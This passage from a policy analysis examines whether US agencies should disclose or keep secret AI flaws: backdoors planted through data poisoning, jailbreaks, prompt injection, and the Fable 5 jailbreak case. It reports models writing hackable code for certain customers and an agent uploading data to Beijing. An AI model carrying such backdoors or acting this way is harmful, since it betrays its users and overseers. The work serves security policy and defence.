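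The purpose of the VEP also suggests that it would not cover a backdoor the agency planted itself. The vendor is the target of such an operation, so disclosing the flaw would mean admitting to the operation and abandoning it. The agency would presumably need approval under the rules for intelligence or military operations. If it used an unknown bug to break into the developer's servers, that bug would qualify for the VEP, but the backdoor the agency left behind probably would not.

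The reasons for having an equities process still apply, and for open-weight models they may be stronger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Each copy keeps the behavior the original learned. An American backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model could end up in American products, and the agency might not know which ones. A backdoor outside the VEP also doesn't get the board's yearly review, where other departments could point out that Americans had started using the model.

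The risk that someone else will use the backdoor depends on how the agency planted it. If the agency poisoned the training data, Kaneko's result means that anyone with the weights and enough examples of the trigger can work out the rule and produce new triggers. If it wrote a check for a digital signature into the weights, only someone with the key can activate the backdoor, which is safer, but keys can leak, as the NSA's hacking tools did before WannaCry.

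### What the US has published about Chinese models

CAISI, a US government office, is to assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name. In an August 2025 letter, senators asked the Commerce Department to identify any backdoors in Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's R1 (Office of Senator Young, 2025).

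CAISI has since published at least five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, one of them jointly with UK AISI.

| Published | Models | What the published results cover |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
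| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking capability, safeguards |

CAISI has not announced a backdoor in any of these models. NIST's summary of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation and the published accounts of the other four don't mention one or describe any test designed to find one.

The tests did find other weaknesses. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found Z.ai's model harder to hijack, and none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried succeeded. These hijacking tests measure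 whether a stranger can mislead a model with prompt injection, not whether someone has already planted a trigger in it.

The censorship tests come closer, because they look for behavior that a developer may have added on purpose. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7 percent in English. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying form of subversion because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover only capability and cost, while the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* concentrates on how well the model can hack and whether it refuses to.

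The lack of a reported backdoor is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The public record may also be incomplete. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security, an online journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release but that the results stalled inside the government. In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results came out the following month, so any pause was short or partial. The House committees' November report has a classified annex.

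The press and private companies have reported some of the more suspicious behavior. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 19 percent more likely to write hackable code when told that the customer was a US defense contractor. Someone may have planted this behavior, or the model may have picked up an unintended association from its training text. In another case, a Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, and the security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times to investigate (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). An agency would need to do similar work before treating odd behavior as a backdoor.

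### When the developer is a suspect

Suppose the NSA has gone further and intercepted a message proving that a popular Chinese open-weight model inserts security holes into code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. American companies use the model in their products. The NSA doesn't know whether the developer planted the backdoor, Chinese intelligence planted it without the developer's knowledge, or someone else poisoned the training data.

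Telling the developer could backfire. If the company planted the backdoor, it would learn that the NSA had found it, and could either use it before American customers react or change the trigger in its next release. An innocent company could publish a clean version for future downloads, but it might also share the warning with its government. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese AI developers increasingly answer to Beijing, so the warning could reach whoever planted the backdoor.

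Telling users avoids relying on the developer but creates other problems. If the NSA publishes the phrase, companies can block it, but criminals can use it against every company that doesn't. If the agency withholds the phrase, companies have to trust its claim that the model is dangerous, and some may suspect that the real aim is to help American competitors. Either way, whoever planted the backdoor learns of the discovery.

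Many users wouldn't know that the warning applied to them. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research on how a country-of-origin label can hide the older models that shaped a product's behavior. A company could believe it uses an American model when the weights were originally Chinese. Even companies that recognize the model may need months to replace it, according to the House committees.

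If the board chose to warn only selected organizations, the best choice would be American companies that host the model for customers. They can block the phrase for all their customers without publishing it, which makes them a partial substitute for the vendor. The government could also advise defense contractors and power companies to stop using the model. Neither step would reach people who run private copies.

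CAISI could help protect the NSA's source. It tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. If CAISI could reproduce the insecure code by a method that any researcher might have used, the government could publish the result without mentioning the intercepted message. The claim that CAISI found the flaw this way would be believable if the trigger were an American contractor's name, because researchers already compare how models treat different customers, but much less so if it were a string of random letters.

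Keeping the backdoor secret might let the NSA use it against the model's users in China, but it would also leave American users open to attack by whoever planted it. If American companies widely use the model, it seems better for the NSA to privately warn those who host it, and then warn the public without revealing the trigger, than to tell the developer first or tell nobody. The NSA could do this under the current charter, but it could also stay silent without asking the board if it assumed that the developer already knew.

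## Weighing disclosure when a flaw cannot be fully fixed

The Equities Review Board weighs each flaw that reaches it using a four-part list of questions in Annex B of the charter. The defense questions cover how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, whether the vendor will release a patch, and whether users will install it. The questions on intelligence, law enforcement and military operations cover how useful the flaw is, whether agencies have another way to get the same benefit, and whether disclosure would reveal a secret source or method. The commercial and international parts contain one question each, about the damage to relations with industry or with other countries if people learned that the government had known of the flaw.

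The annex doesn't say how much weight each answer should get. For the doctoral dissertation *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question*, Polley (2022) interviewed experts on the process and concluded that it represents the government's interests well but those of consumers and industry poorly. Polley recommended expanding the annex to correct this.

### The usual argument for disclosure

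The usual argument for telling a vendor about a flaw depends on four claims: the vendor will fix the flaw, users will get the fix, somebody else would otherwise find the flaw, and the loss to intelligence is smaller than the gain in security. All four are plausible for the NSA's router bug. Daniel and Healey write that even the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell vendors about some of the flaws they held because those flaws were so dangerous.

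The argument for disclosure can fail if even one of its claims is badly wrong. If the vendor can't fix the flaw, or the fix never reaches anyone, the agency gives up a secret without protecting anybody. If nobody else would ever have found the flaw, users of the affected system were in danger only from the agency.

### Whether the vendor can fix the flaw

For conventional software, the board can usually assume that the vendor will issue a patch. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) of Georgetown University questioned whether the same was true of machine learning. They identified four ways flaws in these systems tended to differ from ordinary bugs: the flaws were harder to patch, many systems would always be vulnerable, a flaw could be specific to one user's copy, and demonstration attacks were less useful in practice. The paper came out eight months before ChatGPT, and many of its examples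 concern models that recognize images.

Image-recognition models are easy to fool with faint patterns that people don't notice. The winning entry in a competition to correct this weakness needed additional training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the same kind of attack still worked more than half the time. Cost can also deter developers from retraining. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

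Lohn and Hoffman expected many vendors to leave known flaws in place. A defense against one attack can make another easier. For example, a change that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may help them make a tank appear where there is none. A customer who worries more about false alarms than missed tanks might be right to refuse the update.

Nobody can remove every jailbreak from what a model has learned, and retraining is still slow and expensive. However, developers of hosted models now rely heavily on filters, which they can change without retraining. So they probably can't remove the general weakness, but they can often stop a particular attack, as OpenAI did with its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

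Britain says it excludes some products from its process because there is "no security benefit in fixing a single vulnerability in inherently vulnerable software" (quoted in Lohn and Hoffman). This is true if an attacker can replace the lost flaw without effort. If finding a replacement takes an expert a day, the fix delays experts by a day and discourages attackers who can't do the work themselves. A fix that stops a whole class of jailbreaks helps more. The British argument therefore depends on how easily attackers can find another flaw, which can differ between two inherently vulnerable products.

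Annex B allows for partial fixes. The board is supposed to consider whether users can protect themselves by changing a product's settings and whether other safeguards would reduce the risk. Lohn and Hoffman acknowledge this but object that official guidance treats such measures as a substitute for a patch. They argue that mitigations should come first for machine learning because a patch may never arrive.

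Flaws in the software around a model can usually be patched, but maintainers may be too busy to write the patch. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, and says it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the bugs it has confirmed. Five months into this work, only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8 percent had led to a fix, according to the security company VulnCheck. Many of the rest still needed a human to check them, so they were not all real flaws waiting for a patch. Still, a report from the NSA about an open-source AI program would now join a much longer queue than it would have in 2017.

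### Whether the fix reaches users

Under Annex B, the board also estimates what share of affected systems will still lack the patch after a year, or forever. Unlike a router maker, the developer of a hosted model can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, so the share should be close to zero. If the developer has kept records of past conversations, it can also search them for earlier uses of a jailbreak and perhaps identify the people responsible.

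For an open-weight model, the share of copies left unfixed may be very large, because old copies stay in use and the developer can't find everyone who has built the model into another product. A criminal who wants to use a jailbreak will keep the old version. A company that wants protection from a backdoor has a reason to update, but it has to know about the problem first.

Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommended that disclosure focus less on vendors and more on users and their security staff, who decide how much risk to accept. They can take precautions without any action by the vendor. A phone's owner can turn off face recognition and use a passcode. A company can stop its assistant from reading email sent by strangers, or make employees approve every payment.

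Warning users works best when they are the victims, as with prompt injection and most backdoors. It doesn't help with a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and could exploit the information. The government could instead warn potential victims, such as a water company, that criminals have a new source of hacking advice, but it would probably recommend the same precautions it already recommends.

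Users' copies of the most widely used models have turned out to differ less than Lohn and Hoffman expected. Their example was face recognition on a phone, which adapts to its owner, so a deceptive image might unlock one phone and no other. A hosted language model usually runs on the same weights for all its customers, so a jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for others. Lohn and Hoffman's point still applies to assistants with access to different tools and data, and to companies that train an open-weight model further on their own documents, since this may weaken a backdoor in one company's copy and leave it intact in another's.

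A secret that many users share is also hard to keep. Suppose the government privately warns 100 companies, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the warning within a month. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. With ten companies, it is about 10 percent.

Even a vague leak can now be enough for someone to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about. His AI agents found it, and he could have exploited it well before the public patch. Advice to switch off one feature of a server program could give an attacker a similar hint.

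How much a hint helps an attacker depends on the flaw. An attacker who hears that a server program mishandles files knows which code to search. Hearing that a model has a backdoor is much less useful if the trigger is a string of random letters. The government can therefore warn more companies about such a backdoor at less risk, provided it doesn't reveal the trigger.

### How often other people find the same flaw

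Keeping a flaw secret exposes users to little danger if nobody else is likely to find it. Researchers published two large studies of this likelihood in 2017, and their results differ partly because they counted different things.

RAND found that a secret zero-day in its collection had a 5.7 percent chance of becoming public within a year and a less than 1 percent chance within 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. But over the lifetime of the collection, 40 percent of the flaws became public.

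*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often someone independently reported a flaw that another party had already reported to a vendor. Of 2,679 serious flaws, 340 (12.7 percent) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of just under 8 percent. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report.

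An agency needs to know the chance that someone hostile will find its flaw and tell nobody, which neither estimate measures. Herr told CyberScoop that RAND's question was "How long will your zero-days be secret for?" The Harvard figures are probably too low for the products they cover, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch exists and vendors don't always record duplicates. OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed, had a rediscovery rate of only 3.5 percent, but its records list one discoverer of Heartbleed even though two found it within days of each other. On the other hand, an intelligence agency may hold flaws that are harder to find than those people usually report.

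A leak of NSA tools before WannaCry revealed part of the agency's own collection of flaws. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in those tools, and the vendor had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but five cases are far too few to support a general estimate.

A low rediscovery rate can weaken the case for disclosure in another way. RAND researchers pointed out in a 2017 Black Hat talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that people may rarely find the same flaw because a product has so many. In that case, reporting one protects users only modestly, since attackers can find others.

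These estimates date from before AI could search code well, and duplicates are now much more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, as saying that the project's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Tarreau adds that different people now send duplicate reports every day, which "never happened before". *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, by the Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026), reports that the duplicates arrive within a few days of each other. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers bugs found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", and the project's rules now treat them as public.

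Rediscovery doesn't require the best models. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) selected 95 flaws that their company's AI tool had discovered, then gave ten cheap models the files containing them. The best of the ten found 65 flaws in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Three of them together found 70 for $66. These results probably exaggerate how easily an attacker would find a flaw that the NSA discovered, because the researchers supplied the relevant files and chose flaws that AI had already found.

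*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a different result for six harder bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding flaws. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. More capable models have appeared since the test in May, so the gap may have narrowed.

All this evidence concerns software, so it applies directly to infrastructure flaws. No comparable estimate appears to exist for jailbreaks, prompt injection or backdoors. Experts often find a universal jailbreak within hours, which suggests that another party will soon find one too, though not necessarily the same one.

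This distinction means that, for a jailbreak, the board should estimate the chance that someone finds any input the developer's fix would block. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally obscure jailbreaks and a foreign spy agency finds five of them at random. There is only a 0.5 percent chance that the NSA's jailbreak is among the five, but the agency can still jailbreak the model. Disclosure would help against that agency only if the developer's fix for the NSA's jailbreak stopped all five of the agency's.

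Jailbreaks can also work on more than one model. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues constructed nonsense strings that jailbroke small open-weight models, and found that such strings often worked on OpenAI's hosted models but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. A jailbreak that transfers easily is more likely to become known, because people studying any of the affected models may find it. This makes disclosure more valuable, but only if the agency tells every affected developer.

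Backdoors are at the other extreme. A tester has almost no chance of guessing a long random trigger, though whoever planted the backdoor already knows it. An attacker who knows of a backdoor in one model learns little about other models unless they share its weights or training data.

An agency could estimate the rediscovery rate for some of the flaws it holds by experiment. It could give several publicly available models the affected code, without any hint, and see how many find the bug. For a jailbreak of an open-weight model, it could run automated searches on a private copy. If a cheap tool found the flaw in an afternoon, the agency couldn't reasonably assume that its adversaries would miss it. The method wouldn't work as well for a hosted model, because the developer might notice the searches.

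### The case for secrecy

The AI flaws most valuable to an American agency are probably those in systems that a rival government uses for war or surveillance. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) imagine an American tank brigade whose targeting system relies on computer vision. The enemy makes the system mistake grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the brigade kills six of its own soldiers. The two RAND researchers meant this as a warning to the US Army, but the same trick would be worth keeping secret if it worked on another country's tanks.

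A former CIA official describes two more possibilities in The Cipher Brief, an online national security magazine. A pattern on a vehicle might make a military drone classify the vehicle as civilian infrastructure. An adversary might manipulate the AI that helps intelligence analysts so that it misses something important. An agency could also use a flaw in face recognition to get an informant past a city's cameras. All of these uses are hypothetical, and there is no public record of an agency keeping an AI flaw secret for any of them.

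The United States has no good reason to tell the maker of a vulnerable system about the flaw when only a foreign army uses that system. The case for disclosure is stronger if the same attack works on American systems, perhaps because both sides built on the same open-weight vision model. Even then, the Pentagon may not need the vendor's help. The charter allows a private warning to other agencies, and Waltzman and Szayna suggest safeguards that a military could add itself, such as a manual override and continuous testing during operation. The United States could protect its own drones this way and keep the flaw for use against others, though American companies with similar systems would remain exposed.

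The agency might not know how well such an attack works. Lohn and Hoffman warned in 2022 that demonstration attacks on machine learning were often unreliable outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for example, could fail if the camera got one clear frame from an unexpected angle. Many attacks on cameras are probably still unreliable, especially when the agency can't test them on a copy of the target system. But the agency can no longer safely assume that attacks on language models are unreliable, since EchoLeak needed only a single email to steal data from Microsoft's assistant.

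This change also affects Lohn and Hoffman's recommendation that disclosures include working attacks more often so that users can test their own systems. They considered this less risky than it was for ordinary software. A working universal jailbreak is now dangerous in anyone's hands. The developer still needs it to reproduce the problem, but most users don't.

Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that faster discovery by AI could shrink the pool of flaws that governments exploit. If vendors repair most ordinary bugs, a spy agency may have fewer other ways to reach its targets and will value the remaining flaws more, including weaknesses in models that nobody knows how to remove. But faster discovery also makes it more likely that somebody else will find a secret bug, which strengthens the case for disclosing ordinary bugs.

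Another argument for secrecy is that a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Under Annex B, the board considers how likely adversaries are to work out a flaw from its patch, and whether enough Americans will install the patch to offset that risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of an open-source server program to see which lines changed. As Silvanovich warned, language models can now turn such a change into a working attack almost immediately.

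A fix to a hosted model gives attackers less to study than a fix to an open-weight model. The developer's filters stay on its own servers, so outsiders can see only that certain requests have stopped working. With an open-weight model, anyone can compare the old and new weights, though they may not be able to tell from the changes what the developer wanted to correct. Publishing a dangerous input, such as a backdoor's trigger, is a larger risk.

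### A toy model of the decision

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. It is a toy model with invented numbers, so it can't settle any real case. Disclosure is the better choice when

r × H × e × u > V × e × t + L

The left side is the gain from disclosure, and the right side is the cost. The letters stand for the following:

- r is the chance that someone hostile finds the flaw in a given month.
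- H is the harm to the people the government wants to protect if that happens.
- e is the fraction of attacks that the fix stops.
- u is the fraction of those people who receive the fix.
- V is the flaw's value to the agency each month.
- t is the fraction of the agency's targets who receive the fix.
- L is the cost of leakage, meaning the harm from attackers who learn of the flaw because the government disclosed it.

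Suppose H is 100, V is 2 and L is 1 for every flaw. A bug in serving software has a good patch, but only 60 percent of owners install it. A jailbreak of a hosted model has a poor fix that reaches everyone. A backdoor in an open-weight model has a good fix, blocking the trigger, but only 10 percent of users do so after a public announcement. The government's targets are as likely as anyone else to receive each fix, so u and t are equal.

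| Flaw | r | e | u and t | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server bug | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.08 | Disclose |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 15 | 1.6 | Disclose |
| Backdoor in an open-weight model | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.18 | Keep secret |

The jailbreak has by far the worst fix but also the strongest case for disclosure. A poor fix protects fewer Americans, but it also leaves the agency with more of its access to the target, so both sides of the comparison shrink. When u and t are equal, the gain minus the cost is

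e × u × (r × H − V) − L

The quality and reach of the fix multiply the difference between the expected harm, r × H, and the flaw's value to the agency, V, but they can't change which is larger. For the jailbreak, the expected harm is 50 a month and the value is 2, so disclosure is better even if the fix stops just 3 percent of attacks. The lack of a complete fix is therefore a weak reason to keep a jailbreak secret if others are likely to find a similar one.

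The effectiveness of the fix matters more when the expected harm and the value are close. For the server bug, the expected harm is 5 and the value is 2. If the patch stopped only half of attacks, disclosure would gain 1.5 and cost 1.6, so secrecy would be slightly better. This happens because the leakage cost doesn't shrink when the patch is less effective.

For the backdoor, the expected harm and the value are both 2, so they cancel out. Public disclosure therefore always produces a net loss of 1 from leakage, regardless of how well the fix works or how many people receive it. Persuading every owner to block the trigger wouldn't help, because the agency's targets would block it too.

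A private warning can change this result because it can protect the people the government wants to protect without also protecting its targets. Suppose the government quietly tells the American companies that host the model, and their action fully protects 70 percent of the first group and none of the second. Then e × u is 0.7 and t is zero. The gain is 0.02 × 100 × 0.7, or 1.4, and the only loss is 1 from leakage, so warning these companies is better than silence. The advantage is small, and secrecy would be better again if telling so many companies raised the loss from leakage above 1.4.

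The results depend heavily on r, which is the hardest number to estimate. A monthly rate of 5 percent means a 46 percent chance that someone finds the server bug within a year, about eight times RAND's figure of 5.7 percent. At RAND's rate, about 0.5 percent a month, the expected harm would be about 0.5, less than the bug's value to the agency, and keeping the bug secret would be the better choice even with a perfect patch. The higher rate seems more realistic for popular AI software in 2026, given how often people now find the same bugs, but it would be much too high for an obscure program that nobody else is examining.

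### What the calculation leaves out

The value of r covers only people who have not yet found the flaw. This suits a backdoor planted by someone who poses no threat to Americans, such as a company that uses it only to monitor customers in its own country. If a hostile government planted the backdoor, someone dangerous already has it, and r should be 1. Even with the poor uptake in the example, the gain from public disclosure would then be 9 and the loss 1.18.

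How long a flaw would otherwise last also matters, because the loss from leakage mostly happens once while the other terms recur every month. A flaw that would last for years therefore favors disclosure more than the table shows. For the server bug with the half-effective patch, secrecy is slightly better after one month, but after two months disclosure has gained 3 and lost 2.2. A jailbreak that the developer would have blocked within days anyway can instead favor secrecy more.

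The formula also treats each flaw as if it were the only one. If attackers can easily find another jailbreak, blocking this one prevents less harm than calculated. But the agency also loses less by disclosing it, because it can find another too. Fixes also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as a slower chip or a model that refuses more questions from legitimate security engineers. A developer might reject a fix because of these drawbacks.

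H is an average, so a flaw that will probably do nothing but could cause another WannaCry can have the same H as one that reliably causes modest losses. Officials might reasonably give up more to avoid the disaster. Restricting a flaw is also easier to reverse than disclosing it, because the board can disclose a restricted flaw at its next yearly review but can't take back what the government has told a vendor. This gives the board a reason to wait when it is unsure, although any harm done in the meantime is just as permanent.

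The calculation assumes the vendor wants to protect its users, which may be false if the vendor planted the flaw. It also omits the commercial and international questions in Annex B. These could matter for AI because the government depends on developers' cooperation. If OpenAI or Anthropic learned that the NSA had kept a jailbreak of its model secret for a year, it might give government testers less access, and the government would then find fewer flaws of every kind.

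## What US orders require, and the Fable 5 case

Since 2025, President Trump has signed two executive orders on AI and security flaws. Neither mentions the VEP or settles whether an agency should tell a vendor about a flaw it would rather keep secret. Nine days after the second order, senior officials learned of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They had no established procedure for handling it, and by the next evening the model was offline for everyone.

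### The 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities and into the mechanisms agencies use to coordinate with each other. The order's examples are tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and sharing indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as the address of a server that received stolen data).

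The order's examples all concern defense, and none involves a flaw that an agency has found and might want to exploit. The order therefore seems to mean that a security team at the Pentagon should handle a compromised AI system much as it would handle a compromised mail server. An official could still argue that the VEP is one of the mechanisms the order refers to, since it is an interagency procedure that deals with vulnerabilities. Even if that is right, the order doesn't change the charter's definition or exclusions, so an agency with a jailbreak would still have to decide whether it qualifies. The order doesn't define "AI software vulnerabilities" either. A bug in Triton is clearly one, but a weakness in a model's weights may not be.

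The duty applies to only three of the ten members of the Equities Review Board. It leaves out the Justice Department and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The order also exempts national security systems, which include classified military and intelligence networks. This exemption concerns the government's own systems. It excuses the NSA from applying the order to its classified networks, but it doesn't address a flaw that the NSA finds in a commercial model.

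The order doesn't require the three officials to publish what they changed, so it's hard for outsiders to tell whether they met the deadline. A company can't sue to find out, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, comes closer to the subject of the VEP because it addresses flaws that the government knows about and companies may not. It calls for federal agencies to share "known AI vulnerabilities" with the private sector "as appropriate", using existing channels for sharing cyber vulnerabilities. However, the plan is a set of policy recommendations, and "as appropriate" leaves agencies to decide what to share in difficult cases. An agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak secret could decide that sharing it wasn't appropriate, and the plan doesn't create a body to review that decision.

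### A clearinghouse for software flaws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The administration later named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle.

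Despite its name, the clearinghouse mainly deals with flaws in ordinary software. If three companies are using AI models to search the same encryption library for bugs, the clearinghouse can divide the code among them. When one of them reports a bug, the clearinghouse can check that it is real, decide how urgently it needs repair, and help get the patch to banks and hospitals. The order describes these tasks in terms of software vulnerabilities and patches. These tasks address the problem Daniel and Healey described, that AI finds bugs faster than people can fix them.

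A bug in Triton would fit this arrangement well, because Triton is software and Nvidia can issue a patch that thousands of owners then have to install. A jailbreak of a hosted model fits poorly, because the model's developer changes the filters on its own servers and there is no patch for the clearinghouse to distribute. A backdoor in an open-weight model leaves thousands of owners with something to fix, but there may be no patch to give them. The order doesn't prevent members from discussing jailbreaks or backdoors, but none of the tasks it gives the clearinghouse require them to.

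The clearinghouse doesn't replace the VEP for ordinary bugs either, and the NSA has a role in both. The order doesn't specify whether government staff who find a bug while working at the clearinghouse must submit it to the VEP, send it straight to the vendor, or do both.

Another part of the order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough. The purpose is to assess how well a model can hack, but government testers may well find flaws in the model too.

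Those flaws could be exempt from the VEP. The order makes early access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and the VEP's charter exempts flaws obtained under a non-disclosure agreement. If an NSA tester found a jailbreak during an early examination, the agency might argue that the exemption applied even if nobody had told the developer. A rule meant to protect companies' secrets would then let the agency withhold a flaw from the company that developed the model. The agreement with the developer could prevent this by requiring testers to report whatever they find.

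None of this was ready when the Fable 5 case began. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the clearinghouse was not due until 2 July and the early-access arrangement was not due until 1 August.

### How the jailbreak reached the White House

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are their 5.1 successors. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to selected organizations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

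Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides also disagreed over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

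Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Soon after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's restrictions on hacking, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's competitors.

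Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether they had found their own jailbreaks. CNAS says researchers at several companies jailbroke the model, but Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

### What officials told Anthropic

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that nobody had previously told Anthropic the government saw the release as such a threat. Both accounts could be true if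 the earlier conversations were about the jailbreak and the word "threat" came up only in the afternoon.

The formal order came after that deadline had passed, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national, or any user abroad, use either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology counts as an export even if the person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before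 used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the export controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official described the company's response as "recklessness".

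Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. In its statement that evening, the company acknowledged that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed to be the basis of the order. But it had no written explanation of why officials considered the jailbreak dangerous or what repair they would accept.

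Officials may also have had reasons that they didn't give the company. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company, and the evidence behind the suspicion is unclear. Some critics suspected the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

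### How serious the jailbreak was

A jailbreak can succeed without producing anything dangerous, because developers often set their filters to block more than they need to. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that harmful ones would be less likely to get through. The company calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that reaches only into the margin gets the model to do something blocked as a precaution. More serious jailbreaks unlock specific harmful tasks, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

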